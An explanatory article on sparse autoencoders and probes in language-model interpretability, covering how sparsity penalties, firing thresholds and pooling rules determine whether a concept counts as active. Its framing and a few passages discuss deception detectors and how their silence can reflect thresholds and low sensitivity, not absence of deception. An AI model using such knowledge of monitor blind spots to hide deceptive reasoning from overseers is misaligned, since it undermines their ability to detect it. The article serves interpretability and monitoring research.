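# Presence and magnitude: deciding when a language model has a concept active

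## What it means to say a concept is active

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, particularly large language models, arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it processes text and try to match them to concepts a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Python code, or lying. They often report that a concept was either "on" or "off" while the model wrote its answer. But they measured a number, and somebody had to decide how large it must be to count as "on".

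Deciding whether a concept is active matters most when the verdict is that it's inactive. Suppose a developer runs a deception detector alongside its model and is reassured when the detector flags nothing. There may have been nothing deceptive going on inside the model, or the detector's score may only have fallen below a threshold that its builders chose for other reasons.

### From text to a score

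A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The model describes each token with a list of numbers, which each layer updates using the tokens around it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write it as $\mathbf{z}_n^{(l)}$, for token $n$ at layer $l$, in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. A model with 30 layers that reads 100 tokens therefore produces 3,000 activations, each hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

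We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah splits the hypothesis into two properties: arrows for different concepts add together when the concepts occur together, and stretching an arrow changes a concept's intensity without changing its meaning.

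If that is right, we can score a concept with a dot product, multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines the score of an activation $z$ for a concept $c$ this way, as $s_c(z) = \langle z, v_c \rangle$, where $v_c$ is the concept's direction. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token with activation (2, 0, 1) would score 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. A token with activation (−1, 3, 0.5) would score −0.2, even though its vector is longer, because it points in a different direction. A positive score indicates alignment with the concept, but 0.1 and 10 are both positive, and the dot product doesn't set a threshold above which the concept counts as active.

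### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for directions is the single neuron, that is, one entry in the list. It works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works tolerably well so long as few concepts occur at once. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for a way to write each activation as a sum of a few directions taken from a much larger stock,

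$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th direction and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of it in this activation. Their model had 512 neurons in the layer they studied, and the dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 entries.

The tool that finds such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations and then rebuild them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set it out in three steps:

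$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each dictionary entry. The dot product of that row with the activation, plus an offset, is the entry's pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets small pre-activations to zero, and its output is the entry's magnitude $f_i$. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by its magnitude, then adds up the results and a fixed offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A dictionary entry, with its direction and its value on each token, is called a feature, or in some papers a latent. Each feature has one vector for reading the activation (its encoder row) and another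 for rebuilding it ($\mathbf{d}_i$), and the two can point in different directions.

The function $\sigma$ determines whether a feature is on or off. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced it with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own positive threshold $\theta_i$ and sets any pre-activation below it to zero. If a bridge feature has pre-activations of 2.0, 0.4 and −0.3 on three tokens, its magnitudes are 2.0, 0.4 and 0 under ReLU, but 2.0, 0 and 0 under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. The feature is therefore on for the second token in one dictionary and off in the other, even though the language model is the same.

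Training pulls in two directions. The SAE minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})),$$

in which the left-hand term punishes bad reconstructions and the right-hand term punishes the use of many features, with $\lambda$ fixing the exchange rate. The penalty $S$ may be the sum of the magnitudes (the L1 penalty) or a plain count of the features that are not zero (L0). These equations remain in current use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries on Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for the smallest model they aimed at 80 or 160 active features per token out of roughly 16,000 or 65,000. Zero is the normal reading, then. On a typical token at least 99% of the features are off.

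A person or another language model names a feature after training, by looking at the texts on which it takes high values. The training itself includes no label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Bricken and colleagues chose to stay agnostic about whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

### Probes

A probe is a separate classifier that detects a chosen concept from a model's activations alone. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model, and train the probe to tell the two groups of activations apart. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* illustrates the method with Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Most probes are linear, meaning that the probe learns a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and its score is the dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, usually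 with an offset.

A probe needs labels and finds only the concepts someone thought to look for, while an SAE needs no labels but may have no feature for the concept of interest.

The two kinds of score are also related. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, substitute the SAE's reconstruction into the probe and get

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

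The probe score is the sum of each feature's magnitude times its alignment with the probe. Many weakly active features could therefore add up to a high score, and a feature zeroed by the firing threshold adds nothing.

### Three things "on" can mean

When someone says that the concept of lying is active in a model, they may mean that the model represents lying, in the sense that its activations carry information about it. They may instead mean that a particular detector can read that information, or that the model's output depends on it, so that removing the information would change the answer.

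*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that can be recovered from a network's activations from information that later computation uses. Whether a particular detector finds the information is a separate question, because a given probe or feature may miss what a better one would recover. Definitions of "representation" also differ. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the criteria of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who counts a pattern as a representation only if the system uses the information in performing its task. A looser definition allows a representation to go unused, so whether information is present and whether it is used remain separate questions. The evidence suggests that they need to be kept separate.

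*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies an image model trained to report how many objects a picture contains. The model treats patches of the picture much as a language model treats tokens. In the final layers, probes on the patches that hold objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet copying those activations from one picture's run into another's did not change the answer, so the output did not depend on the count in those patches. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one object's activation from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying one patch from a three-object picture also raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3, so the output depended on something less than a representation of the total, rather than on an accurate count that the probes had missed. If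 the only detector had been a dictionary with no feature for the count, the final-layer patches would still have represented the count, even though the detector could not read it and the output did not depend on it.

Language models show similar gaps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate nesting depth (its estimates correlated with the truth at 0.67), but removing the directions it relied on from the activations did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Further interventions, inside the attention step that selects which earlier tokens to use, indicated that the depth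 and distance directions do help to steer that selection. So when one way of removing a concept leaves the output unchanged, the model may still be using the concept.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the comparison on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with a probe for truth and an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Some of that gap arises because the probe ranking ignored magnitudes. A feature can align perfectly with a probe and contribute nothing because it is inactive on the tokens in question. When Tiwari and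 colleagues accounted for magnitudes when picking features, the share of flipped answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

A detector can miss a concept that the model represents. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but a dictionary of 13 million features had entries for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Anthropic also distinguishes a detector's specificity (how likely the concept is to be present when the detector fires) from its sensitivity (how likely the detector is to fire when the concept is present). Researchers find specificity easier to check, because they can look at the texts on which a feature fires. To check sensitivity, they have to find the concept in a large body of text without the detector's help. Anyone who takes a detector's failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent needs to know the detector's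 sensitivity.

### From a score to a verdict

Even with a good detector, four choices stand between the score and the word "on".

- The training penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes for fewer active features, so "off" becomes a more common reading with no change in the language model.
- The firing threshold, which settles the smallest score that a dictionary reports as anything other than zero.
- The pooling rule. Scores belong to tokens, while people usually ask about a whole answer or conversation. Goldberg and colleagues compare several ways of getting from one to the other, among them the average over tokens, the last token and the maximum.
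- The alarm threshold, the pooled score above which a monitor flags the text. Goldberg and colleagues set theirs separately for each concept, on labelled validation data, at the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms. Someone who monitors for a rare event might instead fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags anyway.

These choices interact. Suppose a five-token sentence has scores of 0.4, 0.3, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 for some concept.

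| Pooling rule | All scores kept | Firing threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Last token | 0.1 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the maximum score flags the sentence and the last token's score does not, regardless of the firing threshold. The average flags it only if the four weak scores are kept. Whether they should be kept depends on what weak scores represent.

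### Three answers about magnitude

Researchers have defined an active concept in three ways, with somewhat different aims: a dictionary that people can understand, a full account of a computation, and a detector that works.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, hold that a feature should represent presence. Many SAE features make sense to a human reader only at high values, and they worry that a dictionary can encode uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active feature. They therefore binarise the features, forcing each to be 0 or 1. Magnitude is noise here in the sense that the human explanation of the feature does not cover it.

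*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that showing a feature is active exactly when a concept is present is only part of an explanation. One must also explain why the feature took the value it did, or argue that the value doesn't matter. In a small model from the paper that writes Python code, a single internal channel tracks how deeply lists are nested, with different values outside a list, inside one, and inside a list within a list. Treating the channel as simply on or off would merge at least two of these three cases.

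Goldberg and colleagues argue that most tokens that belong to a concept score no differently from tokens that do not, and that the reliable evidence is a few extremely high scores, which they call SuperActivators. They count a concept as present if even one token scores above a high threshold, and they ignore all lower scores.

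## How sparsity penalties and thresholds set a feature's value

Knowing why a score is weak helps in deciding whether to keep it. The language model may represent the concept only faintly, but training the dictionary also lowers scores. The penalty used in early SAEs reduces scores that were already low by the largest proportion.

### The L1 penalty subtracts a constant

Suppose a dictionary has a single direction, of length one, and let $x$ be the dot product of an activation with that direction. The SAE reports a magnitude $a$, which can't be negative. Under an L1 penalty the best $a$ is the one that minimises

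$$\tfrac12 (x-a)^2 + \lambda a .$$

The penalty charges $\lambda$ for each unit of magnitude. The slope of the total cost is $a - x + \lambda$, which reaches zero at $a = x - \lambda$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive for every allowed value of $a$, so the cost is lowest at $a = 0$. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$a = \max(x-\lambda,\; 0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, scores of 3, 0.6 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.1 and 0. The two scores that stay above zero each lose 0.5, which is 17% of the strong feature's score and 83% of the weak one's. The strong feature was five times the size of the weak one in the activation, but it is 25 times the size in the dictionary's output. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. The Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty, has the same side effect, which people who work on SAEs call shrinkage.

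In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the same constant subtraction for an SAE with one feature to learn, and pointed out that the feature gets a value of zero if its true strength is below the constant. They also measured the effect in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

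Heavier penalties shrink feature values more. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, which equals 1 when reconstructions have the right size overall and falls below 1 when they are too small. In one layer of Google's Gemma-7B, an L1 dictionary with about 28 active features per token had a $\gamma$ of 0.88. A dictionary with a larger penalty and about 10 active features per token had a $\gamma$ of 0.77, so its reconstructions would have fitted best if enlarged by 30%. These figures understate how much weak features shrink, because strong features contribute most of a reconstruction's length.

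### A flat charge leaves the magnitude alone

Now replace the charge per unit with a fixed charge $c$ for being on at all, which is the one-direction version of an L0 penalty:

$$\tfrac12 (x-a)^2 + c\cdot\mathbb{1}[a>0].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a>0]$ equals 1 if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting $a = 0$ gives a loss of $\tfrac12 x^2$. Any positive $a$ gives a loss of $c$ plus the remaining reconstruction error, so the best positive choice is $a = x$, with a loss of $c$. The feature is therefore on when $\tfrac12 x^2$ exceeds $c$, that is, when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{2c}$, and it then keeps its full value, a rule called hard thresholding. If $c = 0.125$, the threshold is 0.5, the same as before.

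| Score $x$ | L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | L0 penalty, $c = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The same two features are on under both rules and only their magnitudes differ, so checking whether a feature is above zero gives the same answer in either dictionary. But if an analyst ignores everything below 0.2, which seems reasonable if small values look like noise, the middle feature counts as off in the L1 dictionary and on in the L0 one, even though both dictionaries were given the same activation.

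Although the L0 penalty is much better behaved, SAEs were first trained with L1 because training follows the slope of the loss, and the L1 penalty slopes everywhere. The L0 penalty counts active features, and this count has no useful slope because it is flat except at the point where a feature switches on, where it jumps. However, halving every magnitude and doubling the length of every direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. A magnitude of 2.5 therefore depends partly on this convention, and comparing magnitudes across dictionaries makes sense only if the dictionaries share it.

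The formulas describe how the penalties push $a$, but trained SAEs follow them only approximately. An SAE can't set $a$ freely on each token, because its encoder computes thousands of magnitudes in one pass, from directions that overlap.

### Rescaling, and why it falls short

Wright and Sharkey's repair leaves the trained dictionary largely in place and gives each feature a multiplier $s_i$:

$$f_i' = s_i\, f_i .$$

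They froze the encoder, removed the sparsity penalty and trained the multipliers on reconstruction alone. This cut the squared reconstruction error by 6% and recovered 16% of the damage to the model's next-word predictions caused by substituting reconstructions for the real activations. Retraining the decoder directions as well raised the two figures to 9% and 24%. When they let the encoder change too, the dictionary lost much of its sparsity, so they kept the encoder frozen.

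These gains are modest, and the formula for soft thresholding suggests one reason. It subtracts a fixed amount from a feature's values, and multiplying them all by one factor can't fully undo that. For example, if a feature scores 3 on one token and 0.6 on another, subtracting 0.5 leaves 2.5 and 0.1. The best single multiplier, about 1.21, turns these into 3.02 and 0.12. The strong value is now about right, but the weak one is still a fifth of what it should be. Rescaling also leaves a value of 0 at 0, so it never turns an "off" feature on.

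Features with weaker average activation needed larger multipliers, as the formula predicts (the correlation with log strength was −0.71). Features that fire often also needed larger multipliers (a correlation of 0.79 with log frequency), although frequency should not matter under the one-feature derivation. Shrinkage in a real dictionary is therefore not just the constant given by that derivation, and Wright and Sharkey do not explain the effect of frequency.

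### Gated SAEs: one path for presence, another for magnitude

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start their Gated SAE paper from the observation that an encoder's output has two uses. Whether it is above zero settles that the feature is on, and its size estimates how much of the feature there is. Sparsity requires a penalty on the first. On the second the penalty only introduces bias. So they split the encoder in two:

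$$f_i = \mathbb{1}\!\left[\pi_i^{\text{gate}} > 0\right]\cdot \text{ReLU}\!\left(\pi_i^{\text{mag}}\right).$$

The gate and the magnitude path measure the activation along the same direction, but each has its own offset, and the magnitude path can have a different scale. Suppose the score along that direction is $x$, the gate computes $x - 1$, and the magnitude path computes $x$. A score of 0.8 puts the gate at −0.2, so the feature is off. A score of 2 puts the gate at 1, so the feature is on, and its value is 2 because the 1 is subtracted only in the gate.

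The sparsity penalty applies to the gate's positive scores and not to the magnitude path. The gate's on/off step has no slope to follow, so the training adds a third term to the loss: the gate's scores must also be able to rebuild the activation by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. This teaches the gate to open for features that help. (Quirke and colleagues' binary dictionaries, by contrast, keep the presence verdict and discard the magnitude.)

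On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ close to 1 and needed about half as many active features as L1 dictionaries for comparable reconstructions. Human raters found the features from both about equally interpretable.

To test how much of that improvement came from correcting the magnitudes, the same team took an ordinary L1 dictionary, froze its directions and learned a new scale and offset for every feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the dictionary to worse directions, which are a bigger problem for anyone using an old L1 dictionary than values that are too low.

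### JumpReLU: the threshold as a price

Because the two paths of a Gated SAE share a direction, the whole arrangement is equivalent to a single score with a threshold. In the example above, the feature is off below 1 and equal to $x$ above it. The later JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues keeps that rule:

$$f_i = \pi_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\pi_i > \theta_i].$$

With no second path and a flat charge of $\lambda$ for each active feature, this is hard thresholding, applied feature by feature.

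The missing slope comes back as a problem, since a small change in $\theta_i$ changes nothing on a token whose score is far from it. Averaged over a great many tokens, though, a small rise in the threshold switches off a few features and keeps a few others from switching on, and the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work out its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

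Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the feature's score lands at the threshold, and $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that switching the feature off there would add. In practice, both are estimated from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold stops moving when the bracket is zero, meaning the marginal benefit of keeping the feature equals the penalty $\lambda$. In the single-direction case, $\tfrac12 x^2$ and $c$ balance in the same way.

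A firing threshold marks the score below which, on average over the training text, a feature reduces the squared error of the reconstruction by less than the sparsity penalty it adds. This comparison doesn't account for whether a person would say the concept is present, or for how later layers of the language model use it. A direction could be small in the activation but still important to the output, and this training procedure would not reward keeping it.

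### TopK and BatchTopK: features compete

OpenAI took a different route. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dispense with the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest scores on each token:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big).$$

TopK dictionaries have no penalty on magnitude, so they should not shrink feature values. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested this by fixing which features were on, then searching for the non-zero values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU dictionaries the values rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down. In TopK dictionaries they did not tend to rise. The largest dictionary in the paper has 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

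Under TopK, whether a feature is on depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. Suppose $k = 2$ and the bridge feature scores 0.6. It is on if the other features on the token score 3 and 0.4, but off if they score 3 and 0.7. On a token where the scores are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the first two features are on despite their low scores. A feature in a TopK dictionary may therefore be off only because other features scored higher, which is a drawback in a detector. Gao and colleagues list the fixed count among their method's limitations and say it would be better to constrain the average number of active features per token.

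Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the scores of a batch of $n$ tokens and keep the $n \times k$ largest. If $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens with scores (3, 0.7, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.05, 0.02), the four largest scores are 3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, so the first token gets three active features and the second gets one. In a dictionary they trained, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with the fewest were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

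*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to setting a separate sparsity penalty strength for each token, while BatchTopK uses the same strength for the whole batch.

Left like that, a feature's being on would depend on whatever other texts happened to share its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold, namely the smallest surviving score in a batch, averaged over many batches:

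$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{f_{ij} : f_{ij} > 0\}\big].$$

In the two-token batch above, the smallest value kept is 0.1. The result behaves like JumpReLU in use, except that every feature has the same threshold.

### What current dictionaries use

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries for language models all date from 2024, although the TopK and JumpReLU functions are several years older. The field has since narrowed its choice, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, treat JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. He et al. (2026) chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 dictionaries, citing a slight advantage over Gated and TopK SAEs and the good record of Gemma Scope, an earlier public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its dictionaries with BatchTopK and then switches to a fixed threshold.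 With either method, the finished dictionary usually has a fixed threshold that keeps scores above it at full size and sets those below it to zero.

Gating hasn't died out. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, object to a different feature of the standard rules, which is that a strongly negative score counts as off. Their features can be positive, negative or zero:

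$$\text{state}_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \pi_i > \delta_i^+ \\ -1 & \pi_i < -\delta_i^- \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Signed features are meant to let "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" share one direction instead of taking up two features. As in the older Gated SAE, the thresholds decide whether a feature is on without changing its size. At a matched 64 active features per token, dictionaries of half the width reconstructed about as well and had far fewer features that never fire. But when Wieciech and colleagues had features rated blind, raters could seldom name opposite meanings for a feature's two sides, so the sign so far seems more useful for saving space than for identifying concepts.

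### Every threshold makes two kinds of mistake

With shrinkage mostly out of the way, the main question about a current dictionary is where its thresholds lie. Rajamanoharan and colleagues include a toy case in the Gated SAE paper that makes the difficulty concrete. A concept is present half the time. When it is absent, the score along its direction is not zero, because other concepts have directions that overlap with it and leak into the score. The toy case models this leakage as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the concept is present, scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The properties of the normal distribution then fix the error rates at any threshold:

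| Threshold | Fires although the concept is absent | Stays off although the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |

The two distributions overlap, so no threshold avoids both false firings and missed cases. The threshold is $\sqrt{2c}$, where $c$ is the sparsity penalty, so penalties of 0.5 and 2 give thresholds of 1 and 2. Quadrupling the penalty from 0.5 to 2 would make the dictionary look much cleaner, with a seventh of the false firings, but it would miss half of the real cases.

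The example also shows the problem with ReLU, which uses one number both as the threshold and as the point from which it measures magnitude. If that number is 0, the feature has the right value when the concept is present, but it also fires on half of the tokens where the concept is absent. If it is 1, a typical score of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the outputs corrects the typical score, but 1.5 then becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. JumpReLU can have its threshold at 1 and still measure from 0, so it leaves scores of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 unchanged.

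Real concepts are present much less than half the time, which makes a larger share of firings false. If the concept occurred on 1% of tokens and the two distributions stayed the same, about 94% of firings at a threshold of 1 would be false, because tokens without the concept would far outnumber tokens with it. At a threshold of 2, the share would still be 82%. Raising the threshold reduces the share of false firings, but a high threshold also makes the feature miss many of the tokens where the concept is present.

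The toy model's inventors say they never tested it and that it "could be totally off", and a real feature may separate the two cases better than these bell curves do. There is some evidence for the qualitative point, however. Gao and colleagues generated simple explanations of features, in the form of short text patterns, and used them to predict when each feature would fire. The explanations captured more than one and a half times as large a share of the firings for TopK dictionaries as for ReLU dictionaries with similar L0, with a small loss of precision. We would expect this if many of the ReLU features' firings were leakage that fits no pattern.

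Further evidence suggests that the weak values in L1 dictionaries contribute little to reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU dictionary with a light penalty and then cutting off its small values was sometimes more efficient than training with a heavier penalty. Their experiment tested only reconstruction, so the weak values could still affect the model's output.

### Noise near the threshold

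When many scores lie close to a threshold, small changes in those scores can switch many features on or off. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) studied SAEs that add random noise to every pre-activation before selecting which features are on. They used a one-layer language model and dictionaries of 2,048 features, with a target of 256 active features per token for the JumpReLU dictionaries.

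Without noise, L0 was about 270. At the two noisiest settings, it fell to 122 and 203. Baker and Li attribute this drop to noise pushing scores below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At the third-noisiest setting, however, L0 rose to 331, then returned to around 270 as the noise weakened further. A learned threshold does not hold its sparsity target when the scores are noisy, and L0 can end up above or below that target.

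TopK always keeps $k$ features, but noise easily changes which ones. Baker and Li ran the same token through a trained TopK dictionary twice, with fresh noise each time. At the noisiest settings, the two sets of active features overlapped barely more than random choices would. Even at the weakest noise, fewer than half of the features in one set also appeared in the other, compared with about 83% for JumpReLU. TopK's selection is this unstable because the scores near the cutoff are so close together. In a TopK dictionary trained without noise, the typical gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped was 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the weakest noise in the experiment.

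These numbers are not error rates for dictionaries in use, because an ordinary SAE adds no noise and so always gives the same features for the same activation. Near-ties were also probably more common here than in practice, since 256 of 2,048 features is an eighth of the dictionary, and current dictionaries have under 1% on at a time. But in those dictionaries too, the last few features selected seem likely to be only just above the cutoff, and a slightly different wording of the same sentence might well replace them with others.

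### The wrong L0 changes what a feature means

So far the directions have stayed fixed, and the threshold has only affected when a feature fires. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the wrong sparsity level also distorts the directions, so that features mix several concepts. They hold that L0, the number of active features, has a correct value. Most earlier papers treat it as a free choice, with fewer active features giving simpler descriptions and more giving better reconstructions.

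The evidence comes from artificial data, where the correct directions are known. The smallest experiment had five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. One of the five tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The features for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the shared concept's direction. When the concepts tended to exclude each other instead, that component was negative. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together in language, so a feature for French poetry could contain a small negative component of the direction for Harry Potter.

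Training can move a sparse autoencoder (SAE) away from a correct solution when the SAE is allowed fewer active features than there are concepts present. Under that limit, a direction that mixes a concept with others that often occur alongside it reconstructs more of the activation than a pure direction does. The loss function measures only reconstruction, so training favors the mixed direction. In an experiment with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, an SAE restricted to 5 active features reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with all the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had earlier reported the same kind of merging in dictionaries with too few entries overall.

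Setting L0 too high also does damage, but less. With 18 active features, many of the learned directions were still correct, while with 5, all of them were mixed.

This casts doubt on the usual way of ranking the methods. The Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU papers all support their proposals with plots of reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the true dictionary would have ranked below the mixed one. JumpReLU's better reconstructions at a given L0 are therefore weak evidence that its features are closer to the concepts in the model. A separate point in JumpReLU's favour is that, on the artificial data, its dictionaries settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths when trained with a recipe from Anthropic.

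Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, if there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the dot products between a dictionary's directions and arbitrary activations. If the directions are pure, most of these dot products should be near zero, because most concepts are absent from most tokens. Directions that mix several concepts have nonzero dot products with nearly every activation. They therefore train dictionaries at many values of L0 and choose the value that makes these dot products smallest. On the artificial data, the method gives the correct value of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, it selects the same range in which dictionaries are best at detecting labelled concepts from a handful of features, which is some evidence that it measures the right thing. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0 by this standard. The two targets of He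 and colleagues, 80 and 160, apply to the same layers of the same model, so at most one of them can be right if a single correct value exists there.

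## What features respond to at high and low values

The right threshold depends on what the scores near it mean. The simplest way to find out is to read the texts on which a feature fires, from its highest values to its lowest. Researchers who do this repeatedly find that the texts match the feature's name at high values and match it less as the values fall, but they disagree about why.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

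The best-known case comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 of them on for an average token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check how well that name fit, they took roughly 1,000 of the feature's firings and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each one from 0 to 3:

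- 0: the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the passage has something to do with the bridge, but only vaguely, or not near the token where the feature fired.
- 2: the token is loosely related to the bridge, or the text near it is.
- 3: the name cleanly identifies the text.

At the top of the range, nearly every passage was about the bridge. At lower values, the passages were about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the ratings fell. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in the other three features they examined this way. One of these, for transit infrastructure, fired weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts. They had picked all four features because the meanings were easy to state, so a typical feature may well do worse.

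Scaling Monosemanticity offers several explanations for what the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to at low values. The value could reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the model could use weak values for related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The dictionary may have failed to separate the bridge from similar concepts. Overlapping directions inside Sonnet itself could also interfere with each other, or the feature's name could be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low values.

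Setting weak values to zero throws information away if they express confidence or a related idea, but just cleans up the output if they come from a faulty dictionary. Templeton and colleagues lean towards zeroing the very weakest values, which they expect to be "not especially meaningful". They had seen that rounding these values down to zero could make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

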